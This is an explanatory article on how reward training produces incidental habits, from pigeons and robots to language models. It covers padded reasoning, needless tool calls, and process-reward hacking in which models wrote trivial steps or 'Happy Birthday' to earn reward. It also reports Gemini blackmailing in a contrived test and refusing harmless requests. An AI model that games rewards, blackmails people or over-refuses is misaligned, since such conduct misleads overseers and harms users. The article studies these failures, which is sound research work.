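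Chance pairing was a separate problem in the same game. Every agent received its team's reward, so an agent that happened to be jumping when a teammate scored got credit for the jump. Iskander and colleagues used larger batches to counter this, which is consistent with the earlier calculation of drift. They also blocked actions that could have no effect at that moment, which they found essential for stable training.

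### Rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually brings a gain, and moving back brings a loss. In Klassen's bicycle example, the potentials along the route are 0, 3, 6 and 9. Each move forward still earns an extra 3, but each move back now loses an extra 3. A move forward and a move back lose 2 in total, as they did before the designer added the extra rewards.

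To see why this works in general, we can add up the extra rewards as the agent goes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and every later potential cancels in the same way. After T steps, only the two ends are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent goes around a loop and returns to s₀ after T steps, its discounted shaping rewards add up to (γᵀ − 1)Φ(s₀). Without a discount, this is zero. With a discount and a positive potential, each lap brings a small loss, and the losses from looping forever add up to Φ(s₀). Finishing also loses Φ(s₀) in total, provided the potential is zero where the episode ends. Shaping therefore lowers the return from looping forever and from finishing by the same amount, so it doesn't change which is better.

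The same holds for any policy and any starting state. If Q is the value of an action before the designer adds the potentials and Q′ is its value afterward,

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The last term doesn't depend on the action, so it can't change which action is best. Each action's advantage also stays the same, because the action's value and the state's value both fall by Φ(s). In the checkpoint example, if a potential replaces the reward of 1, the loop has no reward of its own, and finishing is the better choice at every discount.

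Suppose the panel's potentials are 0 for red, 0.2 for green, 0.4 for blue, 0.6 for white and 0 once the food arrives, with γ at 0.9. Pressing C under the blue light earns 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14. Pressing D then earns the food minus the potential of the white light, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Together, the two presses are worth 0.14 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.50. If the agent touches E first, it loses 0.04 at once and gets the 0.50 one step later, for a total of 0.41. The touch reduces the total by 0.09, the same as with food alone, so the potentials neither encourage the touch nor help to remove it.

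Ng and colleagues also proved that other added rewards can make a bad policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A flat reward of 0.2 for each new color on the panel is safe as long as no press can turn the light back. But if the programmer borrows a remedy from animal trainers and makes a touch on E return the light from blue to red, the agent can press A, press B, touch E and start again. At a discount of 0.9, repeating this loop forever is worth (0.2 + 0.18) / (1 − 0.729) = 1.40, while pressing A, B, C and D is worth 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + 0.729 = 1.27. Each measure is sensible alone, but together they make the endless loop more rewarding than the full sequence. With potentials, the agent would lose 0.4 for going from blue back to red.

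A designer still has to choose the potentials. The ideal choice is the true value of each state, which the designer rarely knows, so a rough estimate has to do. Klassen describes a test in which an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. One estimate was

Φ = −(5 − n − 0.5)/5 × t

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is roughly how many steps a direct trip to the goal would take. If t is 40, the potential rises from −36 to −28 when the agent picks up its first flag, so the flag brings about 8. The agent can't collect this twice, because the state includes a record of the flags it already has.

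### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem compares finished policies and doesn't cover what happens while an agent is still learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, adding potentials leads to the same updates as starting with different value estimates. Potentials therefore act as a good first guess, and an agent that starts with one will probably need fewer attempts. That leaves less time for accidents, but a few lucky runs can still strengthen a touch on E. If the touch doesn't reduce the total reward, a policy that includes it is as good as one that doesn't, and adding potentials doesn't change that.

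The theorem also takes the original reward as given, so adding potentials to the CoastRunners score would have helped the boat find its lagoon sooner. The program has to reset the potential to zero when an episode ends. Otherwise, if a time limit stops one run under the white light and another under the red, the first run keeps a bonus for getting partway.

When an algorithm scores whole attempts, the potentials can cancel out entirely and have no effect. If every attempt starts from the same state and there is no discount, the potentials add the same constant to every attempt's total reward. GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group's average. Developers who use process rewards therefore have to credit each step separately.

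### Waiting in the corner

An agent can also learn an unneeded act that earns no stage reward. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained a standard algorithm, A2C, on four games whose rewards lead away from the best strategy. In one, *Invest*, the agent gives points to a banker and later gets more back. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 game ticks, the red banker turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue banker turns 5 into 10 after 90.

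Untrained agents bumped into all three bankers by accident and did fairly well. With training, they first learned to avoid the bankers, because each investment brought an immediate loss and the profit came much later. They dropped the blue banker first, then the red and then the green, in order from longest delay to shortest. Later they went back to the green banker, but with an odd routine. After investing, the agent ran to a far corner on the right, waited there for its money, then ran back and invested again. All five separately trained agents did this, though some chose the top corner and others the bottom.

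The corner had no effect on the payout, and waiting next to the banker would have let the agent reinvest sooner. Bontrager and colleagues compare the routine with the behavior of Skinner's pigeons and suggest that the agent happened to be in that spot when an early payout arrived. This would explain why some agents went to the top corner and others to the bottom, but chance alone is unlikely to have sent all five to the right-hand side. Running there took about as long as the green banker's delay, so the agent could have used its position on the screen to track the time, much as extra pecks may have helped pigeons fill a two-second wait. Each agent probably settled on its particular corner by chance, then kept going there because its arrival regularly coincided with a payout.

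Agents using the routine still averaged about 70 points, while five of the six planning programs scored below 18 and the sixth scored 190.

In another game, *Flower*, the small rewards themselves misled the agent. A flower is worth nothing as a seed and ten points when fully grown. The agent learned a circuit through all the flowers. As it got faster, it began picking them before they had grown, and its score fell. It averaged 229 points, compared with 605 for the best planning program.

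### Best for the subtask, worse for the task

Hierarchical systems divide a task among separate policies, which creates another way for subgoal rewards to go wrong. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) presents MAXQ, a method in which a programmer defines when each subtask ends and assigns a "pseudo-reward" to each possible ending based on how desirable it is. The agent uses this pseudo-reward only to learn the subtask.

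A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most total reward of all the policies the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A policy can be recursively optimal without being hierarchically optimal.

Dietterich's example is a robot that has to leave one room and reach a goal in the next, at a cost of 1 per move. The first room has two exits. The goal is two moves from the upper exit and six from the lower one. Suppose the robot starts two moves from the lower exit and four from the upper one:

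| Exit | Moves to leave the room | Moves from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Upper | 4 | 2 | 6 |

If the subtask is just to leave the room, the robot takes the lower exit and wastes two moves. More practice will not help, because the robot already does the subtask perfectly. The programmer could fix this by giving the two exits pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6, but would need to know in advance how long the rest of the trip is from each exit.

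A small mistake in defining the subtask can be much worse. Suppose the robot can also move back to the first room, and the programmer ends the second subtask when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most places in the second room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot keeps leaving and re-entering forever. Counting only the goal as a success fixes this case, but Dietterich found such mistakes hard to avoid in larger tasks. In all of these cases, the subtask directly rewards the unwanted behavior.

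MAXQ keeps pseudo-rewards from distorting the choice of subtask. It learns two values for each subtask. One includes the pseudo-reward and is used to choose actions inside the subtask, and the other leaves it out and is used by the higher-level policy to decide which subtask to run. The robot's higher-level policy is therefore based on the true value of leaving by the lower exit, but it can't make the subtask use the upper one.

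Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because it makes subtasks reusable. A policy for leaving a room that doesn't depend on what comes next can serve in many tasks. But reusing a skill also preserves any extra actions in it. Suppose an agent has a skill for turning the blue light white by touching E and then pressing C. If the programmer freezes the skill, a higher-level policy can choose whether to run it but can't remove the extra touch. It will learn only that the skill takes two steps, and the touch will appear in every task that uses the skill.

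A new task might even penalize touching E. If the skill is frozen, the agent can respond only by avoiding the skill. If the skill is still learning, whether it learns from the penalty depends on how it is rewarded. MAXQ adds the pseudo-reward to the task's own reward, so the skill would learn from the penalty. In a system that trains each skill only on reaching its subgoal, the penalty would have no effect on what the skill learns.

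Later skills can also come to depend on where the touch leaves the arm, so cleaning up the earlier skill may make a later one fail. Similarly, in Thrailkill and Bouton's rats, extinguishing one act weakened the act next to it. Freezing does have an advantage, since a skill that is clean when the programmer freezes it can't drift into new habits.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Many of these mistakes look obvious afterward, so how often do people who know the field make them? In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for a simple game. Food is in one corner of a small grid and water in another. The agent should spend as few of its 200 steps hungry as possible. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10%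 chance of becoming thirsty.

The participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. In 53% of cases, the policy that earned the most reward was the wrong one for at least some positions of the food and water. Almost everyone (97%) added intermediate rewards, although the available algorithms could learn the game without them.

The usual mistake was to rank the situations from worst to best, which 83% of participants described doing. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty only, 0.3 for hungry only and 1 for neither. Under these rewards the agent earns the most by standing at the water and drinking indefinitely, even though the ranking looks reasonable.

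A rough calculation for food and water nine steps apart shows why. An agent that stays at the water is thirsty about a tenth of the time, so it averages 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step. A trip to the food brings nine steps at 0.3, then about ten steps of eating at 1, then nine thirsty steps back at −1. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and the agent may well become thirsty before it arrives. The participant had judged each situation separately, but the agent adds up rewards over time, which only 30% of the participants mentioned.

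Trying several rewards and keeping the best one didn't reliably help. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and settled on one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. Booth and colleagues also found that changing the discount factor could make a reward work far less well. With one set of reward values, average totals were 87,000–102,000 at a discount factor of 0.8 but only 5,000–20,000 at 0.99.

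The participants had one hour, most were students, and one class in the subject was enough to qualify. A robotics team with months to test its rewards would catch an agent that only drank. But real tasks have far more than four situations, and 92% of the 24 experts in a separate survey had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

### Staged rewards in today's robots

Robotics researchers have mostly not adopted potentials. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) notes that most successful applications in robotics used simpler rewards that lack the theorem's guarantee. Stage rewards, however, are common, partly because a single measure of distance to the goal can become uninformative or misleading during a long task, according to *SARM* (2025). To fill a drawer, for example, a robot must first open it, which brings the objects no closer to their place.

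Recent designs are meant to prevent particular failures. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) divides a task into seven stages and allows only forward moves between them, so a robot can't go back and complete a stage twice. It also increases the rewards for whichever stage the robot was in when its last attempt ended. This should help if those rewards are highest when the robot moves on, but it would make the problem worse if the robot can earn them by staying where it is, as the Lego arm did.

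*Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns the stages of a task from expert videos, then rewards both progress within a stage and the move to the next. To prevent reward hacking, the method limits rewards in situations unlike those in the videos and checks that the robot has grasped the object. A check like this could have prevented the robot from being rewarded for flipping the Lego brick.

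Some programs now write the stage rewards themselves. In *RoboStep* (2026), a generated program for pushing an object with a stick has four stages: approach the stick, lift it, touch the object with it and push the object to its target. Each stage has a test for completion and a score, which *RoboStep* calls a potential. The score for touching the object is

√(contact × held)

so a robot that touches the object without holding the stick gets zero, where a simple average would give it half. The score for the last stage is 0.7 for the outcome, 0.2 for contact and 0.1 for holding the stick. If a designer paid this score at every step, a robot could collect 0.3 each time just by resting the stick against the object. Paying only for increases in the score would remove that income.

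*InterEvolve* (2026) has an AI agent write a reward and a transition test for each stage of a humanoid robot's task. The robot's policy is frozen, so each stage's reward only selects among the policy's existing behaviors. The reward scores about 50,000 recorded states, and the highest-scoring states determine which behavior the robot uses. The method can't edit the behavior it selects, so if the frozen policy swings an arm whenever it reaches for a box, the robot will probably still swing its arm when the reward selects reaching.

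*RoboLongR* (2026) uses the final outcome to check the stage rewards. The method looks for attempts that repeatedly earn high rewards but end in failure, and uses them to correct the reward. This would expose a boat that circles in a lagoon or an arm that never lets go of its brick, but not a robot that touches E on the way to C, because that robot's attempts succeed.

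## Which incidental behaviors appear in language models trained by reward?

A language model that pads its reasoning can still get the right answer, just as a robot that touches E on its way to C still finishes its task. Whether training encourages the padding depends partly on what earns a reward and how often. An outcome reward comes once, like the food at the end of the panel, while a process reward comes after every step, like a reward for each new color of light. Many developers also add small rewards for particular acts, such as writing the answer in a required format or calling a tool (for example, a web search or a program that enlarges part of a picture).

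*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token (a word or part of a word) in a response the same advantage. If a correct response has 900 tokens and 600 of them repeat a finished calculation, the repetition gets two-thirds of the credit. As with the touch on E, this credit cancels out on average if the repetition is equally common in wrong answers.

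### Padding in correct answers

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) examines 1,880 correct responses from leading models. By its main measure, more than 60% of the reasoning was redundant in every combination of model and benchmark. By a second measure, which used a separate model to recover the answer, the figure was above 30%. In six of the eight combinations, a judge could work out the answer from just the first step of the typical response.

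Reasoning that follows the first correct answer can still be useful. A model that reaches the right answer at once may need further reasoning to confirm it, and a check that changed nothing this time might catch an error in the next problem.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* attributes the redundancy to outcome rewards that ignore length, and proves that under such a reward the best policy never stops reasoning. This holds only if more reasoning keeps making a correct answer slightly more likely, since otherwise stopping at some point would be just as good. The proof therefore applies to steps with a tiny benefit and doesn't explain a step with no benefit, such as the touch on E.

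### Needless searches and tool calls

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tracks tool calls in models trained with an outcome reward alone. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls to 6.8. The trained models consistently made more calls than the problems required, even by a generous estimate, and smaller models increased their calls especially fast.

Drift should reduce tool use as often as it increases it, so a rise in several models suggests a steady correlation between tool calls and success. Tools may help most early in training, when a model can solve few problems alone, and the model may keep the habit after it stops helping. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) explains that a standard outcome reward does not penalize a needless call as long as the final answer is right.

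GRPO also can't compare searching with not searching if every attempt in a group includes a search. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Learning When Not to Act* by including tool-free attempts in each group and penalizing redundant calls, mainly on easier problems. In three comparisons with ordinary GRPO, their agents made 18–25% fewer tool calls and performed 7–10% better, so they didn't need the extra calls to match its performance. But the method also changed how much weight each token received, so the improvement may not have come from making fewer calls.

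An outcome reward does not always lead to overuse. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports experiments with models that can crop and enlarge pictures. With an outcome reward alone, Qwen2.5-VL continued to benefit from its tool calls, and the harm from them decreased. When the researchers added 0.1 to the reward for every correct answer that used the tool, the model called it much more often, including on questions it could already answer without it, where a call could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

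This bonus is like rewarding the learner for touching E, provided that it goes on to reach the food. The bonus is only 0.1, compared with 1 for a correct answer, but GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct and two of them use the tool. Those two earn 1.1 and the others earn 1, so GRPO scores them about +1.73 and −0.58. Two correct attempts and six failures would get the same scores without a bonus. So once a model always solves a problem, the bonus reinforces tool use as strongly as the reward for a correct answer earlier reinforced solving the problem.

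In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a similar bonus quickly made a model rely on tool calls, but raising tool use to 100% brought only marginal gains. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists more selective designs. Some scale the bonus by how much the tool helps on each question, and others give a tool-using attempt less credit if another attempt in its group succeeded without the tool.

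### Paying for every step

Process rewards can cause much worse padding. An early demonstration comes from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model by today's standards, and tested it on the MATH benchmark:

| Reward during training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
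| Outcome only | 30.6% |
| Outcome and process | 11.2% |
| Outcome and process, with both of the remedies described below | 31.4% |

The 11.2% comes from the first pass through the training data, and performance fell further after that. The model had learned to write many trivial steps. When asked to find the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which earned process rewards of 0.98 and 0.93. Later steps were single words or an emoji and still earned 0.1 or 0.2 each. The response earned about 146 in total, although no step could earn more than 1.

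A second model assigned these scores, which were high because of how it was trained. Gao and colleagues labeled a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. "Understand pattern" meets this criterion because it doesn't prevent later steps from reaching that answer. The score thus measures how promising the solution looks so far, not how much the latest step contributed. When the model solving the problem receives this score at every step, it is rewarded for staying in a promising position, just as the Lego arm earned more reward by holding its brick.

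One remedy, Delta, rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next step's, so that most of the scores cancel, as potentials do. Suppose three steps before the final answer score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their sum is 2.4, but Delta gives a total of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.9. If the model repeats the first step and gets another 0.9, the sum rises to 3.3 but Delta's total stays at 0.9. The other remedy, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so a step can lose reward but never gain any. With both remedies, the process reward no longer did harm, but it improved on the outcome reward by less than one percentage point.

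Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the trouble comes from adding the scores up. They propose judging a solution by its worst step. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. Here is how the two methods treat an invented solution with one mistake:

| Step | Its own score | Sum from here on | Worst-step method |
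|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Make a plan | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Calculate incorrectly | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| State the answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

When the scores are summed, restating the problem produces a high total even though the solution fails. A second restatement would raise the first step's total to 2.7 but leave the lowest score at −0.5.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to about 30%. The model had learned to write thinking steps without solving the problem. With the worst-step method, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best version averaged 48–49%, about the same as with an outcome reward. The method reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about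 30% as many training steps.

Worst-step scoring didn't prevent every kind of reward hacking. Around training step 270, the process reward rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun writing responses such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The scoring model reads from left to right and judges each step without seeing whether more steps follow, so it gave these openings high scores. When a different baseline penalized responses for having more steps, the model put everything into one very long step.

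Adding an outcome reward on about a tenth of the 8,000 training problems prevented the late failure and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that improvement came from one benchmark of 40 problems, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%, so the evidence is stronger for greater stability than for greater accuracy.

Even this combination failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in another model. The model began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in correct answers, so the outcome reward reinforced the repetition, and training collapsed within five updates. Most failures in these experiments came from directly rewarding the wrong thing, but this one also depended on an outcome reward that credited the whole response.

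Under worst-step scoring, padding no longer earns extra reward. But a harmless extra step doesn't lower the reward either if it scores above the worst step, so a habit like the touch on E could survive.

### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

The best-documented incidental behavior in a widely used language model is a tendency to mention goblins often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward for a playful writing style.

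In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who chose the "Nerdy" personality. This option gave the model instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

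The instructions explained part of the quirkiness, but not why mentions of goblins kept increasing from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to be higher for responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

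A badly designed reward directly favored the creature words, such as "goblin". OpenAI wanted a playful style, and its reward gave especially high scores to one expression of that style. If chance had been responsible, the reward should have favored the creature words in about as many datasets as it disfavored them. The goblins look like a hitchhiker trait only relative to what OpenAI intended, because they went along with playfulness.

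The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the word "goblin" from the effect of the writing around it. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and those may have affected its reward. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same responses and scoring them again would show how much the word itself contributed.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit also spread to responses without them. OpenAI tracked how often the model used the creature words with and without the Nerdy prompt as training progressed, and found that use increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though from different starting levels. This can happen because the same network produces both kinds of response.

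Later training could then reinforce the habit without the original reward. OpenAI reuses some of a model's responses in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. If rewarded responses that mention goblins become examples, the next round of training directly teaches the model to mention them. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

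OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with a Nerdy option. Some of the evidence for this account is circumstantial, since OpenAI did not train a second GPT-5.5 without the creature examples. Still, the reward is a convincing explanation for how the habit started, and the reused responses plausibly explain why it continued.

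### Rewards from a coin toss

The Nerdy reward consistently favored something, whereas Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested rewards that contained no useful information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before training, its accuracy was 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
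|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues trace much of this to a behavior the model already had. It wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, though it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to more than 90%.

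An experiment without training supports this explanation. Shao and colleagues made the model begin each response with a sentence saying that it would use Python, and its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, by 21.6 points. Random rewards also had little effect on, or worsened, Llama models and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

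However, using code more often can't explain the whole gain. If the model had used code in every response and been as accurate with it as before training, it would have scored 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points instead of 21.4. Shao and colleagues suggest that training may also have encouraged other helpful habits, such as less repetition.

Researchers can more easily see where such habits come from when they train models from scratch on open data. In one set of experiments, several reinforcement-learning algorithms each made a model converge on one dominant kind of output and amplified patterns from its earlier training. Models of different sizes converged on different kinds of output, even when trained on the same data mixture.

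### Did random rewards really improve the model?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that *Spurious Rewards* and several similar papers underestimated how good the models were before training. A model may be able to solve a problem but lose points because the prompt is unsuitable or the grading program can't find its answer. Cheng and colleagues measured the same Qwen model at 71.8% on MATH-500 before training, while Shao and colleagues' model reached about 70.8% after training with random rewards. Random rewards may therefore have recovered performance that a better prompt would have produced without training. Shao and colleagues also found that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could substantially improve the model's initial score.

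Other critics suspect that the model had seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) introduced newly generated arithmetic problems to avoid using ones the model had seen, and only correct rewards produced stable gains on them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Shao and colleagues' own results also suggest caution. On a 2025 competition too recent for the models to have seen, training without correct rewards produced changes ranging from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

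Researchers also disagree about how random rewards could push a model in a consistent direction. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, so random rewards should cancel out over many attempts. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability, favors what the model already does often. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.6 can rise to 0.72, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the gains from random rewards were no longer reliable, though some runs still improved by chance.

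Chen and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Their runs often improved with clipping turned off. A version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model also improved, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before its training became unstable.

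Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If c of G attempts are correct, the expected loss of reward for the correct ones, compared with accurate rewards, is

c(G − c) / G

If c of G attempts are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct attempts a total advantage of c(G − c)/G, before dividing by the spread of the rewards. With 16 attempts, this is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Random rewards reduce the expected advantage to zero, however good the model is. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

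In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its original training. They trained both versions on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. With responses written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With responses written by the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Something in the later version therefore helped it gain more from the same training, and memorized test problems cannot fully explain the difference.

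The results also depended heavily on luck. In one of its 16 runs on the earlier version's responses, the later version went from 13.5% to 80%. Without that run, its average gain would have been only about 0.4 points. This looks like drift that occasionally leads to a useful ability.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, a still later version of the model scored up to 68.5% on real problems, up from 20.5%. When they removed the instruction too, it never scored above 23%. The rewards contained no information about mathematics in either case, but the instruction probably brought out mathematical habits that training could strengthen.

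### Are random rewards like free food for pigeons?

Random rewards make Qwen2.5-Math write Python code more often, but they don't increase coding in models that had no such habit. Similarly, giving a hungry pigeon food regardless of what it does mostly brings out things it already tends to do. In both cases, the learner's existing tendencies help more than the reward schedule in predicting which behavior will increase.

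However, the reasons may be very different. Food makes a pigeon approach the hopper and search for seeds, whether or not it reinforces any particular act. A reward of 1 has no such effect on a language model, which never experiences the reward and changes only through the update that follows. GRPO also makes unlucky responses less likely by scoring them as worse than average, whereas Skinner delivered food by a clock and never marked a bird's behavior as a failure. It is unclear whether early luck, amplified by later updates, played any part in Qwen's behavior.

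Unlike a pigeon's head-bobbing, which brings no extra food, Qwen's code reasoning went along with better answers on a test that wasn't part of the training reward. The code was incidental in that Shao and colleagues had not asked for it, but it wasn't useless. The same training might have made the model worse if its most common habit had been a bad one. One version of OLMo had such a habit, writing code in 98% of its responses even though it was right only 21% of the time with code, compared with 40% without it.

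### Traits learned by imitation

A trait that appears after reinforcement learning isn't always caused by it. Google DeepMind tested this directly in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* by comparing the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning.

The team tested the two kinds of model on ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones and cheating on a programming task, and looked for unwanted behavior in responses to 50,000 real user prompts. The two kinds behaved very similarly, so most safety-related traits in Gemini seem to come from the initial training and the fine-tuning examples. Google DeepMind warns that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

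This is a good reason to check whether a model already had an odd habit before reinforcement learning, rather than assume that the reward caused it. It doesn't contradict the experiments on tool calls, which measured a change during reinforcement learning itself, and the Gemini comparison didn't focus on padding or needless searches.

A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, examined where three of Gemini's traits came from. Gemini sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, expressed negative emotion after users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, and used blackmail in a highly contrived test. The team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training, using responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro in one version and from the models OLMo had originally learned from in another.

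Blackmail and doubts about the date persisted with Gemini's responses but not with the others. Most of the difference came from the responses to a few prompts: 734 where a response mentioned a date, for the doubts, and 540 that led to role-play, for blackmail. The team suggests that the model learned a general tendency to play roles and that this made blackmail more likely. Deleting these prompts altogether had almost no effect, which is a problem for anyone trying to remove such traits.

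A reward could still be the original source. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a finished model that has itself had reinforcement learning, and the team notes that a behavior a teacher model acquires that way becomes easier to pass on. The goblins may have reached GPT-5.5 in a similar way. Fine-tuning a new model on its predecessor's responses can therefore make a trait seem to come from imitation when a reward created it in the predecessor.

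Negative emotion, by contrast, decreased when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to OLMo's, but hardly depended on which model had written the responses. The cause may be prompts in Gemini's training data that lead to frustrated replies, or a lack of examples showing how to respond to repeated criticism.

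## How can developers find and remove incidental behaviors in trained agents?

When a model doubts the date or keeps mentioning goblins, its developer can often look up what it did in training and how much reward each attempt earned. Animal trainers rarely have such complete records. The records make it easier to trace a habit to its cause, but only after someone has noticed the habit.

### Comparing rewards with and without the act

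OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing responses to the same task with and without creature words. For each task, the comparison is

difference = average reward with the act − average reward without it

Each task needs its own comparison, since an act may seem to help just because it is more common on easy tasks. Suppose an agent attempts two panels equally often. On the easy one it succeeds 90% of the time and touches E on 60% of attempts. On the hard one it succeeds 30% of the time and touches E on 10% of attempts. Touching E makes no difference to success on either panel. But if the developer pools the attempts, the agent succeeds on 81% of those with a touch and 48% of those without one.

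A difference within one task can still have several explanations. To narrow them down, the developer can edit recorded attempts so that only the act changes, then rerun the reward program. If the reward changes, the program rewards the act directly. If it stays the same, the act probably accompanies something else that earns reward. If attempts with and without the act earned about the same reward throughout training, chance is the more likely cause, and retraining with a different random seed should produce a different behavior. Retraining a large model for this check is expensive, so a developer might repeat only the stage in which the act became common.

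The comparison fails if every attempt includes the act, and it can't explain a habit that came from fine-tuning examples. Someone also has to decide what to count. OpenAI counted goblins and gremlins because a researcher happened to notice them, and it found the other creatures only later.

### Deleting a step and rerunning the rest

Another test is to take one step out of a successful run and see whether the rest still works. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives the effect of a step e as

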